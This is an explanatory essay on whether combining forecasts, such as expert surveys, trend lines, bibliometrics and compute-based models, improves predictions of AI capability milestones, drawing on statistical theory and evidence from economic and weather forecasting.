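# Does combining forecasting methods improve predictions of AI capability milestones?

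## What it means to combine forecasts, and when the arithmetic favours it

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) give a date for a milestone, or a probability of reaching it by some date. A milestone is a specified ability or test score whose arrival people can later check, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* notes that expecting transformative AI in 5 years rather than 50 changes which safety work is worth starting. Such forecasts come from surveys, trend lines, publication counts and models of computing power, and they have at times differed by decades. Planners can pick the most convincing forecast or use forecast combination, which means turning two or more forecasts of the same quantity into one by a stated rule.

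Combining forecasts is an old practice outside AI. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the statistician Francis Galton visited a contest to guess the weight of an ox in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the correct weight. Formal study took off in 1969 with a paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) surveyed more than 200 publications and concluded that combining raises accuracy, whether the forecasts come from people or from statistical models, calling the results "virtually unanimous". However, much depends on the comparison, because beating a typical forecaster is far easier than beating the best one.

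### Four kinds of AI forecast

Expert elicitation means asking informed people for probabilities or dates in a structured way. The organiser defines the milestone exactly and chooses a panel, which may consist of AI researchers or superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Each panellist estimates either the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability reaches a given level, and the organiser usually publishes the median. People can weigh signs that no data series records, such as slowing progress in a promising method. But panellists read much the same papers and watch the same product launches, so a thousand answers may contain far less information than a thousand independent ones would.

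Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to estimate when it will cross some threshold. The measurements might be test scores or the computing power behind the largest models, which has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010, according to figures in *Forecasting*. The forecast can be wrong because the process that produced the past data changes, which economists call a structural break. It can also be wrong when the trend continues, because a model can reach the threshold score without having the ability people took that score to indicate.

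Bibliometrics means forecasting from counts of papers, citations and patents and the links between them. An analyst fits a growth curve to a field's records, or looks for clusters of papers that have begun to cite each other, to see which topics are growing and when they may mature. The counts measure activity, so the analyst must still guess how that activity will turn into a machine that can do a given task. Companies that stop publishing also drop out of the data just when their work matters most.

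A compute-based model dates a milestone by estimating how much computation it needs and when that much will be affordable. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, starts from estimates of the computation in a human brain and adds assumptions about cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets. The output is a probability for each year. The first step is the least certain because nobody has measured how much computation a human-level system requires, and plausible answers differ by many factors of ten. *Forecasting* also records the objection that such models count computing power but neglect data and new ideas.

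The four methods overlap more than their names suggest. A compute-based model includes trend lines for hardware prices and spending, and its author uses judgement to weight the brain-based estimates. Survey respondents have seen the trend lines, and some have read the compute-based model. This overlap matters a good deal when someone averages the forecasts.

### Pooling within a method, across methods, or by judgement

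Taking the median of 500 researchers' answers is within-method combination, because it pools forecasts of one kind. Averaging that median with the date from a trend line is cross-method combination. The two protect against different mistakes. Pooling 500 answers removes most of the noise from individual respondents, but if the question's wording leads everyone to give dates that are too late, the median will be too late as well. A trend line does not depend on that wording, so its error may at least be in another direction.

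Triangulation means weighing several methods against each other by judgement rather than by a fixed rule. An analyst looks at a survey, a trend and a model, considers which to trust on the question at hand, and writes down a number. Much AI forecasting works this way. The analyst can use knowledge that no formula contains, for instance that a benchmark's questions have leaked onto the internet. But nobody can rerun the procedure on old forecasts to test its accuracy, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the analyst weighed all three methods or started with a preferred one and used the other two to justify it.

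### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, or tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging several estimates helps by shrinking the random error, but it doesn't change a bias they all share.

How far the random part shrinks depends on error correlation, the degree to which forecasts miss in the same direction at the same time. Suppose N forecasts each have random errors with variance s², and any two of them correlate at r. The variance of a sum adds up N variances of s² and N(N−1) covariances of rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

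s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The variance of the average is s²/N when r is zero, so every added forecast reduces it, and s² when r is one, so extra forecasts don't help. The expected squared error of the average is this variance plus the square of the shared bias.

Suppose four methods for predicting the date of a milestone share a bias of 3 years (for example, they all tend to predict too late), and each has a random error of 6 years. The typical error of one method, meaning the square root of its expected squared error, is √(9 + 36), or 6.7 years. If the random errors are independent, averaging the four methods reduces the typical error to √(9 + 9), or 4.2 years. If the random errors correlate at 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 6.3 years, an improvement of about five months over a single method. The table extends the example to other numbers of methods.

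| Methods averaged | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.5 | Typical error, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 4 | 4.2 years | 5.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 | 3.3 years | 5.3 years | 6.2 years |
| No limit | 3.0 years | 5.2 years | 6.1 years |

Even an unlimited number of independent methods cannot reduce the error below the 3 years of shared bias. At a correlation of 0.8, combining methods reduces the error by at most about half a year, and the first four methods achieve three-quarters of that reduction. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) describe a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Under the formula above, N methods with correlation r are equivalent to N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent methods, so four methods correlated at 0.8 are equivalent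 to about 1.2 independent methods, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1.25.

The example assumes that every method is biased in the same direction, which is an unfavourable case for combining. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gives a general form of the formula in which the bias term is the average of the individual biases. If surveys tend to predict dates six years too late and trend lines six years too early, the average bias is zero, which more surveys alone could not achieve. This is the strongest argument for combining different kinds of methods, but whether AI forecasts are biased in different directions is an empirical question.

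The two problems are hard to tell apart after a single milestone. If five methods all predict it four years too late, they may share a permanent bias, or they may have independent biases and one surprise may have thrown off all their forecasts. Only a series of milestones could distinguish these explanations, and AI forecasting has few long series.

Forecasts made by AI systems provide some direct evidence on correlation. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five language models, each with the same search and prompting set-up, 113 yes/no questions about world events from a 2025 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini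 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were similar enough for one to replace the other. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it contributed most because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

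The researchers chose the best team after seeing the outcomes and computed no confidence intervals, so the order of the contributions is more reliable than their sizes. Still, several of these products behaved almost like copies of one another, even though they came from competing companies.

### The average against its parts

The variance formula describes what to expect over many forecasts. In every individual case, the squared error of an average equals the mean squared error of the forecasts in it minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. This identity is exact and requires no assumptions about bias or correlation.

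Suppose four methods forecast a milestone for 2030, 2034, 2038 and 2046, and it arrives in 2033. The forecasts miss by 3, 1, 5 and 13 years, with a mean square of 51. The average forecast is 2037, and the four forecasts differ from it by 7, 3, 1 and 9 years, with a mean square of 35. The identity gives the average's squared error as 51 − 35 = 16, which matches its miss of 4 years.

The proof starts from the fact that each forecast's error equals its distance from the average forecast plus the average forecast's error. When we square this sum and take the mean over all the forecasts, the cross term vanishes because distances from an average sum to zero. The forecasts' mean squared error therefore equals their spread plus the average forecast's squared error. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the same steps for unequal weights.

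Because spread is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast can't exceed the mean squared error of the individual methods, which is also the expected squared error of picking one method at random. In the example, the methods' root-mean-square miss is √51, or about 7 years, while the average misses by 4. But the method that said 2034 missed by 1 year and the one that said 2030 missed by 3, so anyone who knew which of the four to trust would have done better using that method alone.

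*Combining forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) gathered 30 comparisons in which equal-weight averages cut the error of the typical individual forecast by 12.5% on average, with a range from 3% to 24%. Arithmetic guarantees, or nearly guarantees, that no comparison would come out negative, so the real findings are the size of the reduction and the more guarded remark that, under ideal conditions, combinations were "sometimes" more accurate than their most accurate component.

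More spread does not by itself make the average more accurate. If a fifth method puts the milestone at 2080, the spread rises from 35 to 324, but the average moves to mid-2045, more than 12 years late, because the mean squared error of the individual forecasts rises by even more. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn against maximising disagreement for this reason and treat it as one side of a trade-off with accuracy. They also point out that people often cite the identity for cases it does not cover. In this form, it holds only for squared error and a plain average. Taking the median of the five dates would have given 2038 and largely avoided the outlier's effect, but the identity's guarantee does not apply to medians.

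For two forecasts it is easy to see when the average wins outright. Suppose a survey median is 2040 and a trend line gives 2028. If the milestone arrives in 2032, the survey is 8 years late and the trend line 4 years early. Their average, 2034, misses by only 2 and beats both. This is bracketing: the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome, and their errors partly cancel. If the milestone arrives in 2026 instead, the misses are 14 and 2 years, both late, and the average misses by 8. That is exactly the mean of the two misses, so in plain years averaging gained nothing over drawing lots, and it lost badly to the trend line. (Squared error still credits it with a gain, 64 against a mean of 100, because squaring punishes the 14-year miss so heavily.)

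Larrick and Soll, who introduced the term "bracketing", state in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006) that if two judges ever bracket the truth, averaging must outperform the average judge. For the average to beat the better of the two on a given occasion, their forecasts must bracket the outcome and the larger miss must be less than three times the smaller one. Wang and colleagues say bracketing rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar techniques.

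The example that launched the field shows how uneven the benefit of combining can be. Bates and Granger combined two statistical forecasts of the passenger miles that airlines flew in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had 150, a fifth below the better one. In five of the twelve months, one forecast was too high and the other too low. Those months account for about 94% of the reduction from 192, the average of the two methods' mean squared errors, to 150. July alone accounts for more than half of the reduction, with one method missing by 24 in one direction and the other by 10 in the opposite direction.

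The combined forecast was too high every month from May to December, and averaging could not correct that. Liu and Vasnev show that adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast would have reduced the error from 150 to 103. This correction requires regular outcomes, so it could help someone who forecasts a test score every quarter, but not someone who forecasts when a single milestone will arrive, because the first outcome comes only when the forecast no longer matters.

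### Unequal weights

If one method is better than another, it seems wasteful to count them equally. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts. Let their error variances be s₁² and s₂², and their error correlation r. The weight on the first forecast that makes the combined variance as small as possible is

w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

and the second forecast receives 1 − w. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive this by setting the derivative of the combined variance to zero. Two equally accurate forecasts get a half each, whatever their correlation.

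If one method has a random error of 4 years, another has 8, and the errors are independent, the formula gives the better method a weight of 0.8. The combination then has a typical error of 3.6 years. A plain average has a typical error of 4.5 years, which is worse than the better method alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better method gets a weight of exactly 1 and the weaker one adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The second weight is negative because the two methods usually miss in the same direction and the weaker one misses by more, so the best forecast lies beyond the better method's forecast, on the side away from the weaker one's. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights stay between 0 and 1 only while the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is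 0.5 here.

By the same arithmetic, a plain average of two methods beats the better one over many forecasts only if the two are close enough in quality. The weaker method's typical error can be up to 73% larger than the better one's if their errors are independent, but only about 11% larger if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging different methods of forecasting AI could easily fail to beat the best method if that method is much better than the rest and all of them rely on the same news.

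All this assumes that the forecaster knows the variances and the correlation. In practice, people estimate them from past errors, and economists have repeatedly found that the estimates are usually so noisy that a simple average does better. For AI milestones, there is often no record of past errors to estimate from, so the weights on AI forecasting methods are mostly equal or a matter of opinion.

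### Pooling probabilities and dates

Averaging is more complicated when the forecasts are probabilities. The linear pool is the plain average, so forecasts of 2% and 50% become 26%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. This method multiplies the N odds together, takes the Nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For the same two forecasts, the odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1, their geometric mean is 1 to 7, and the pooled probability is 12.5%.

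A further step, called extremising, pushes the pooled value away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power above one. If two forecasters start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, someone who saw both pieces would go to 84%, but every ordinary average stays at 70%. If both had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right and extremising would be a mistake. How far to extremise therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is the correlation problem again.

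| Two forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | The same, odds raised to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% and 99% | 89.5% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2% and 50% | 26% | 12.5% | 5.1% |

The rules give similar results when forecasts are close together and far from 0 and 100%, but differ more when one forecast is extreme. Lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.01% greatly reduces the geometric mean but barely changes the linear pool. Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on whether the confident forecaster has good reason to be confident. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool using the table's 1% and 10% forecasts, in the case of a person who has asked two experts and cannot tell which to trust. If exactly one of two models is right and each is equally likely to be the right one, the plain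 average is the correct probability. Compute-based and trend-based forecasts of AI often rest on assumptions that exclude each other, which favours the linear pool for combining forecasts across methods. The case for the geometric mean of odds is better when combining the answers of many people who each have different scraps of information.

When methods give probability distributions over years, forecasters must also choose what to average. The linear pool averages, for each year, the probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by then. Quantile averaging instead averages the years at which the methods reach a given probability, so the pooled median is the average of the medians and the pooled 10% date is the average of the 10% dates.

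If two methods give bell curves centred on 2030 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, the linear pool and the quantile average both have a mean of 2036. The linear pool has two humps with almost no probability between them, and its middle 80% runs from 2028 to 2044. The quantile average has a single narrow hump centred on 2036, a year that is nearly impossible under either method, and its middle 80% runs from 2033 to 2039.

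According to a formula that Wang and colleagues give, the variance of a linear pool is the average variance of its component forecasts plus the spread of their means. This spread lowers the error of an averaged date but widens the pooled distribution. A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, can therefore be too wide, though the extra width may help if the forecasts were overconfident. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that the quantile average always has lower variance than the linear pool and suggest that this could make it a better forecast. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, is much more sceptical. In data from 49 studies of expert judgement, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the quantile average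 as statistically accurate in 28.

The width of the combined forecast matters a lot for AI because methods have disagreed by decades, and the two rules are easy to confuse. *Forecasting* recommends combining AI forecasts as a mixture, which is the linear pool, and illustrates it with historical cases that suggest 3 to 4 years between breakthroughs and a compute trend that suggests 1.5 to 2. Its pooled answer is 2 to 3 years, with wider confidence intervals. But that is about what averaging quantiles would give, whereas a mixture of the two ranges would put most of its probability above or below 2 to 3 years. The linear pool can also include a method that gives the milestone some chance of never arriving, while the quantile average can't produce a date when one of the dates to average is "never".

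### Scoring the result

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Since the Brier score is a squared error, the spread identity applies to it, and a linear pool of probabilities can never score worse than its components do on average. For a plain average, only the size of the improvement is uncertain. Medians, extremised pools and triangulated judgements have no such guarantee and can score worse than their typical component. Beating the best component requires forecasts of similar quality whose errors differ, and even then it isn't guaranteed. When the best component does beat the combination, it also matters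 whether anyone could have identified that component beforehand. If not, the available choice was between the average and a guess at which method would be best. A survey that looks foolish after the event may therefore have been the sensible choice before it.

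## Economics: averaging forecasts of growth, inflation and business data

Economics offers a long record for testing forecast combination because statistical offices publish new figures every month or quarter, and forecasts can be checked against each release. In *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, Clements (2017) traces the airline example that launched the field to George Barnard, who showed in 1963 that a plain average of two sets of monthly passenger forecasts had a smaller error variance than either set. One set came from a Box-Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. The other came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Bates and Granger made the example famous in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), where they weighted the forecasts based on each method's past errors.

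Bates and Granger's other example is less well known and less favorable to combining forecasts. They forecast a yearly output index for the gas, electricity and water sector with a straight line and with an exponential curve, refitting both each year. Clements reprints the errors for 1950 to 1965 from a later recalculation. The results given don't include the plain average, but its errors can be calculated from the yearly errors of the two forecasts.

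| Forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 263.3 |
| Exponential curve | 84.4 |
| Plain average of the two | about 110 |
| 16% line, 84% curve | 78.8 |
| Exponential curve, corrected for its past bias | 77.0 |

The plain average was less accurate than the curve alone because the line was so much worse. The weighted average beat the curve by about 7%, but its weights were calculated from the full set of errors, which nobody had at the time. It gained because the two methods had opposite biases, with the curve's forecasts too high by 1.1 index points on average and the line's too low by 2.1. A forecaster who corrected each new curve forecast for the curve's average past error would have done slightly better than the weighted average, using only information available in each year. After both methods were corrected this way, giving the line any positive weight made the forecast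 worse.

This supports an objection that statisticians raised in the 1970s, which Clemen records in his review. They argued that if adding another forecast improves a model, the model was missing something and should be repaired. The usual reply is that forecasters often can't tell what is missing, although here the curve's fault was visible after a few years of errors.

### What the reviews found

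Clemen's review gives a "virtually unanimous" verdict, but he calls it a catalogue of research rather than a critical assessment. It includes results from Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition, which covered 1,001 economic series. There, a simple average performed better than a more elaborate combination and did well on most types of series. Another study in the review recommended asking between 6 and 20 forecasters, while a third found that the first two or three supplied most of the improvement.

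Wang and colleagues, reviewing the research more than thirty years later, reach much the same view of simple averages but say more about when they fail. Adding inaccurate forecasts makes the combination worse, so they discuss choosing a subset before averaging. For instance, a forecaster could drop methods that are less accurate than a naive benchmark, then drop one of any pair whose errors are highly correlated. They find little agreement on whether the mean or the median is better.

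### Growth in seven countries

In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) tested combining forecasts that were individually poor. Using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, they forecast output growth separately from each of up to 73 predictors per country. The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts growth only from its past values.

The single-predictor forecasts did worse than the benchmark on average, and a predictor that worked in one period or country often failed in another. Combinations of these forecasts still often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, depended least on how well each predictor had done recently. Stock and Watson remark that this is hard to explain with the standard theory, which assumes that the economy's behaviour doesn't change. If the best predictor keeps changing,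 a forecaster who relies on recent performance will often switch to a predictor after it has stopped doing well.

### The European Central Bank's panel

The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, asked whether any weighting scheme could beat the simple average of the survey forecasts. They tried trimmed means (which discard extreme forecasts), weights based on past performance, estimated optimal weights, and several other statistical methods. To imitate real use, they tested each scheme on outcomes that came after the data used to set its weights.

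Genre and colleagues found that few schemes for combining forecasts beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment. More beat it for inflation, but anyone who tries many schemes will find some that look good by luck. After using White's reality check, a test that allows for this, they concluded that nobody should assume the improvements would last.

Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, were more willing to estimate weights on the same survey. They required every weight to be zero or positive and the weights to sum to one, which rules out the large offsetting weights that highly correlated forecasts often produce. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, say that such limits are inferior in theory but often improve accuracy in practice. The limits work by preventing extreme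 weights, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears.

### 100,000 series

In 2018 the University of Nicosia's M4 competition asked entrants to forecast 100,000 real-world time series. The university reports that 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts for every series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. This count would be more informative with the share of all entries that were combinations, but other results also favor combining. A plain average came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts.

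The winning entry, however, was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl of Uber that put exponential smoothing formulas and a neural network inside one model. *The M4 Competition* reports that its error was close to 10% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three smoothing methods. Entries that used machine learning alone did worse than standard statistical methods. So joining two approaches improved accuracy most when Smyl designed them to work together, which differs from averaging two finished forecasts.

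The runner-up did use estimated weights. Its designers trained a machine-learning system to weight nine standard models according to 42 features of each series. This is an important exception to the rule that simple averages are hard to beat, probably because the system had tens of thousands of series from which to learn which kind of model suits which kind of data.

### Surveys combined with models

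Most of these tests pool forecasts of one kind. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, tested across different methods, which is closer to what people propose for AI. For 14 US economic variables, they compared a survey of professional forecasters with four statistical models: a simple autoregression, a version of it that adds information from many other series, and two non-linear models, one of them a small neural network. The forecasts looked one to four quarters ahead over 1989 to 2006, with 68 forecasts at each horizon for nearly every variable, and the models were fitted only to data available at the time.

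The simple average of the survey answers beat every model in 36 of 56 cases. Averaging the survey with the models mostly improved on the models alone. It improved on the survey alone in some cases, but not systematically.

A likely reason is that the survey answers were already partly based on models. The ECB's forecasters, at least, mostly describe their short- and medium-term forecasts of inflation and growth as model output adjusted by judgement, as Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*. Averaging such a survey with a model counts some of the same evidence twice, and the overlap between surveys and models of AI progress could have the same effect.

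### The forecast combination puzzle

Combined forecasts are usually less accurate when their weights are chosen to minimise error than when all forecasts are weighted equally. Stock and Watson called this the "forecast combination puzzle". It is puzzling because equal weights are among the options, so the chosen weights ought to do at least as well. The standard explanation is that noise in the estimated weights makes the combined forecast less accurate.

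Suppose two unbiased methods for dating AI milestones have typical errors of 6 and 7 years, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weights, 65% and 35%, give a combined typical error of 5.55 years. Equal weights give 5.63 years, so knowing the best weights exactly reduces the typical error by about a month.

A forecaster who doesn't know the best weights must estimate them from how the methods did on past milestones. A few lucky hits or unlucky misses by the weaker method will push its weight too high or too low. Either mistake raises the variance of the combined error by the square of the mistake in the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights are also off, but by a fixed 15 percentage points, so estimated weights do better only if they typically land closer to the best weights than that.

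How closely they land depends on the number of past outcomes, n. If the errors follow a normal distribution, are independent from one milestone to the next and keep the same pattern over time, estimating the weights on N methods multiplies the expected variance by

1 + (N − 1) / (n − N)

With two methods and ten past milestones, estimating the weights multiplies the error variance by 1.125, which raises the typical error from 5.55 to 5.88 years. This error is larger than with equal weights and almost as large as with the better method alone. Estimated weights are more accurate than equal weights only with at least 34 past milestones. With five methods and ten milestones, the variance rises by 80%, because the forecaster must estimate four weights from ten outcomes.

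The result changes when one method is much better than the other. If their errors are independent and typically 4 and 8 years, estimated weights beat equal weights after only four milestones, but beat the better method used alone only after seven. A forecaster with good reason to think one method is far better shouldn't combine it with a weaker one just because averages have a good reputation.

Economists have found further reasons for the puzzle. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that estimates of how errors vary together are unstable without large data sets, particularly when the forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often are. Claeskens and colleagues showed that estimating the weights can even bias a combination of unbiased forecasts, because the estimated weights are themselves random. Wang and colleagues cite contrary work by Zischke and others, which finds that in very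 large samples the variability comes from fitting the underlying models, and estimating the weights adds none. Even if this is right, a result for very large samples is of little use to someone with ten outcomes.

There are usually fewer than ten comparable AI milestones with advance forecasts from several methods. Equal weights are therefore the natural starting point, and choosing which methods to include matters more than choosing their weights. Aiolfi and colleagues warn that equal weights will not keep their good record if poor forecasts dominate the pool. Excluding a method because its assumptions are implausible is a judgement, but others can at least examine the reasons.

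### When the whole panel misses

Combining forecasts can help when the economy changes abruptly, which economists call a structural break. Statistical models with fixed settings adapt slowly, while people can respond at once to an announced change in policy. If a break makes some forecasts less accurate but not others, averaging them limits the error. Aiolfi and colleagues tested this with simulated economies and found that adding breaks made combinations perform modestly more like they do on real data. So breaks explain part of the success of averaging, but apparently not most of it.

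Some breaks upset every forecast, as the euro-area inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 did. Allayioti and colleagues compare the average forecasts from the ECB survey with the inflation that followed. On average, 58 forecasters answer each round of the survey.

| Survey rounds | Two-year-ahead forecast | Actual inflation | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2008 | 1.83% | 2.07% | 0.24 points too low |
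| 2009 to 2019 | 1.64% | 1.29% | 0.35 points too high |
| From 2020 | 1.45% | 6.65% | 5.19 points too low |

Over the first two decades, the average error was less than a tenth of a point because the errors nearly cancelled over time. Forecasts were mostly too low in the first decade and mostly too high in the second. From 2020, every two-year-ahead panel average whose outcome was known by the end of 2023 was too low. One-year-ahead forecasts did somewhat better, averaging 2.05% against an outcome of 5.09%.

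Adding more forecasters would not have helped much. If even one panellist in ten had forecast 7%, the other nine would have had to average about 0.8% to produce the panel's 1.45%. There was also no obvious second method to add. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks make their own staff projections, but over the survey's history their errors have been about the same size as the panel's. The two sets of forecasts differed little during the pandemic and afterwards, and neither has been good at predicting turning points.

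Part of the reason is that forecasters share inputs. Allayioti and colleagues attribute around 80% of the panel's one-year-ahead inflation errors to mistaken assumptions about oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates and wages. Most panellists take their oil price assumption from the futures market, where traders agree today on prices for later delivery. When that market is wrong, dozens of forecasts are wrong together, no matter how much the forecasters' models differ in other ways. Forecasts of AI could have the same weakness if forecasters all assume the same growth in computing power, or if progress speeds up in a way that none of them allowed for.

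The panel did learn from the surge. In a special survey in 2023, three-quarters of respondents reported a sizeable change in the accuracy of their forecasts since 2020, and most had changed their models or long-term forecasts. The share whose models allowed for non-linear effects, in which a large shock does disproportionate damage, rose from about 30% to about 60%. But after forecasting too low during the surge, the panel made one-year-ahead forecasts in late 2022 and early 2023 that turned out too high.

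Forecasters could correct themselves this quickly because they answer the same questions every quarter, and the outcomes of one-year forecasts are known within about a year. By the end of 2023, the ECB had run 100 survey rounds on the same three main variables. A forecast that AI will reach some ability in 2040 isn't part of such a series, because the next milestone will be a different ability, perhaps reached by a different kind of system. Even a series of quarterly forecasts of a benchmark score often lasts only a few years before models reach the top score.

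## Meteorology: weather ensembles, hurricane tracks and climate sensitivity

Weather forecasters get feedback even faster than economists, because they can check most of their forecasts within days or months. Meteorology therefore offers some of the best tests of combined forecasts. Climate scientists have a harder problem when they estimate how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Like anyone forecasting a distant AI milestone, they have several methods but no past outcomes to score them on.

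A weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. Nobody knows the current state exactly, and small errors at the start grow into large ones. Forecasting centres therefore run the same model many times from slightly different starting points, which produces an ensemble, and use the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. But every run has the same model errors, such as a poor representation of clouds. A multi-model ensemble pools runs from several models, so it also covers some of the uncertainty about how the atmosphere works.

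### Seven seasonal models

Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, compared seven European models that simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. Each model produced nine six-month forecasts from each of four starting dates a year between 1980 and 2001. The researchers pooled the 63 forecasts for each date with equal weights. Before the comparison, they removed any constant bias by subtracting each model's own average climate for every place, season and lead time.

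For sea temperatures in the part of the Pacific where El Niño develops, a single model's correlation with the outcome was on average about 10% below the pool's. The worst model's correlation was more than 40% below. The best model's correlation in each case was at most 8% below the pool's and occasionally matched or beat it.

The pool did only slightly better than the best single model, but a forecaster who had to choose one model beforehand would often have chosen the wrong one, because the best model kept changing. Across eight combinations of season and lead time, six of the seven models came first at least once. One model that came first in three of the eight fell 30% behind the pool in another. The model that did worst on sea temperature was among the best on air pressure over Europe.

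The pool's advantage was larger for probabilities. The Brier skill score measures the improvement in Brier score over a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency, so zero means no improvement and one means perfect forecasts. For the chance of an unusually warm summer in the tropics, the seven models scored between −0.064 and 0.095, while the pool scored 0.204. Every model was overconfident, and the pool's probabilities matched the observed frequencies much better. Hagedorn and colleagues also scored forecasts of temperature at a height of roughly 1.5 kilometres for eight regions, four starting dates, two lead times and four kinds of event. The pool beat the single model in 99% of the comparisons.

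Part of that advantage came from having more runs. To separate this effect from that of mixing models, the researchers compared 54 runs of one model for 1987 to 1999 with 54 runs drawn from all seven models. The single model scored 0.170 and the mixture 0.222. Extra runs of one good model seem to explain much of the improvement over nine-run ensembles, though the comparison is rough because the main test covered different years. In a similar test on tropical rainfall, pairs of poor models did worse than a good model with the same number of runs, but every combination of three models did better, and the benefit levelled off at about six models.

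Hagedorn and colleagues describe three situations behind these averages: the models' forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome, they all miss on the same side, or one model is right and pooling dilutes its forecast. They illustrate dilution with forecasts for one point in the tropical Pacific in the summer of 1987. Two models gave a 100% chance that the sea would be more than 1°C warmer than normal, which it was, and the other five gave 0%. The pooled forecast was 30%, so its squared error was 0.49, compared with zero for the two correct models and an average of 0.71 for all seven.

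The researchers conclude that pooling works best with skilful, independent models that have different weaknesses. They concede that averaging would make the forecast worse if one model were better than all the others at everything, but they found no such model among the seven.

### When a mixture beats its best member

Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2006), in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the predictive skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, asked how a mixture of models can consistently beat its best member when it also includes the weaker members' mistakes. Their full study followed in 2008. They simulated forecasts with chosen levels of skill and overconfidence, then mixed them. The mixture could beat its best member, but only when the members were overconfident. In that case, mixing widened the range of the forecasts and brought their average closer to the outcome,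 and even a poor model could help. Real seasonal temperature forecasts from the seven-model project showed the same pattern.

A small example shows why. Suppose a forecaster predicts events that happen half the time, and correctly predicts whether they will happen 75% of the time. An overconfident version of this forecaster always says 95% or 5%, and a well-calibrated version says 75% or 25%. The table gives each version's Brier score alone and after averaging its forecasts with those of an uninformed forecaster who always says 50%.

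| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Averaged with a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (95% or 5%) | 0.228 | 0.188 |
| Well calibrated (75% or 25%) | 0.188 | 0.203 |

Lower scores are better, so adding the uninformative forecast helps the overconfident forecaster and harms the calibrated one. It helps the overconfident forecaster only by pulling extreme probabilities back to where they should have been.

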